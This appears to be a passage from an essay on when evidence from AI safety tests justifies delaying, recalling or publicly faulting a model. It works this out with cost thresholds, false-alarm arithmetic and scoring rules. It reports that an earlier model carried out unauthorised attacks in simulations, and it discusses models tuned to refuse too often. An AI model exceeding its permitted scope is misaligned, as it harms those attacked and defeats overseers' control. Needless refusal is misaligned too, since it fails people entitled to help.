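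*p* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *H*)

Suppose *H* is 100 in some common unit. Delaying a new model for a month might cause a loss of only 5, because customers can keep using what they have. The developer should delay if the model has more than a 4.8% chance of being unsafe. Recalling a product people already rely on might cause a loss of 40, because they would have to replace it in a hurry and some would lose work. The threshold for a recall is therefore 28.6%.

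In the earlier example, a system that failed a test with frequent false alarms had a 25% chance of being unsafe. With these costs, one failure would justify a delay but not a recall. A second failure on an independent test raised the chance to 50%, which would also justify a recall.

A public statement that a product is unsafe has to meet another standard, because it is a claim about the product as well as a choice between downsides. If there is a 25% chance that the product is unsafe, the claim is probably false. An evaluator could still truthfully say that the product failed a test and that its maker should wait.

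A product already in use also has a record of how it has behaved. If thousands of customers have let an agent clean their disks for a year, anyone who calls it dangerous should check what happened to those disks. The record might confirm the test result or show that people rarely meet the situation that triggers the unsafe behavior. An unreleased product has no such record, and releasing it to get one would expose customers to the danger. Delaying the release also gives the developer time to run further tests that could settle the question.

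A delay prevents only the harm that a release would cause, which is why the Critical level also calls for safeguards during development.

### The cost of false alarms

The low threshold also delays safe systems. Of the 360 systems that failed in the earlier example, 270 were acceptably safe, so a rule that delays every system that fails would delay three safe ones for each unsafe one. If delaying a safe system does 5 units of harm, those delays do 1,350 in total, while stopping the 90 unsafe systems prevents 9,000. But if an unsafe system did only a tenth as much harm, the rule would prevent only 900 units, less than the delays cause.

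The case for acting on weak evidence is much stronger for a model that might attack hospitals than for one that is sometimes rude. It is weaker when the delay to release is long or people badly need the product. For example, withholding a model that finds security flaws keeps it from people who would repair the flaws as well as from attackers.

While OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which had carried out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations. If the newer model had exceeded its scope less often, the delay would have left customers with the more dangerous model. Developers should therefore run the same test on the model customers already have before deciding whether to delay a new one.

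Developers can also overreact by changing a model so that it refuses too often. Research published by Anthropic in November 2026, as reported by Business Standard, recommends testing for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but fail a person in distress who needs a kind reply and directions to human help.

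The scoring rule also affects the failure rate. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, a model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a 20-reply conversation has an 18% chance of failing (1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>). A company that set its limit using single replies would see failures jump after switching to this test, even though the model had not changed.

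A company that expects a failed test to delay its product or surface later in a liability case has a reason to run fewer or easier tests. The EU's directive slightly weakens this incentive, because a product that breaks a mandatory safety requirement is presumed defective whether or not its maker tested it.

Developers have not agreed on how strong the evidence must be before they stop development. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI says it will advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Until developers share a standard, two of them can reach opposite decisions from the same test result, and the more cautious one may lose customers to the other without making those customers any safer.
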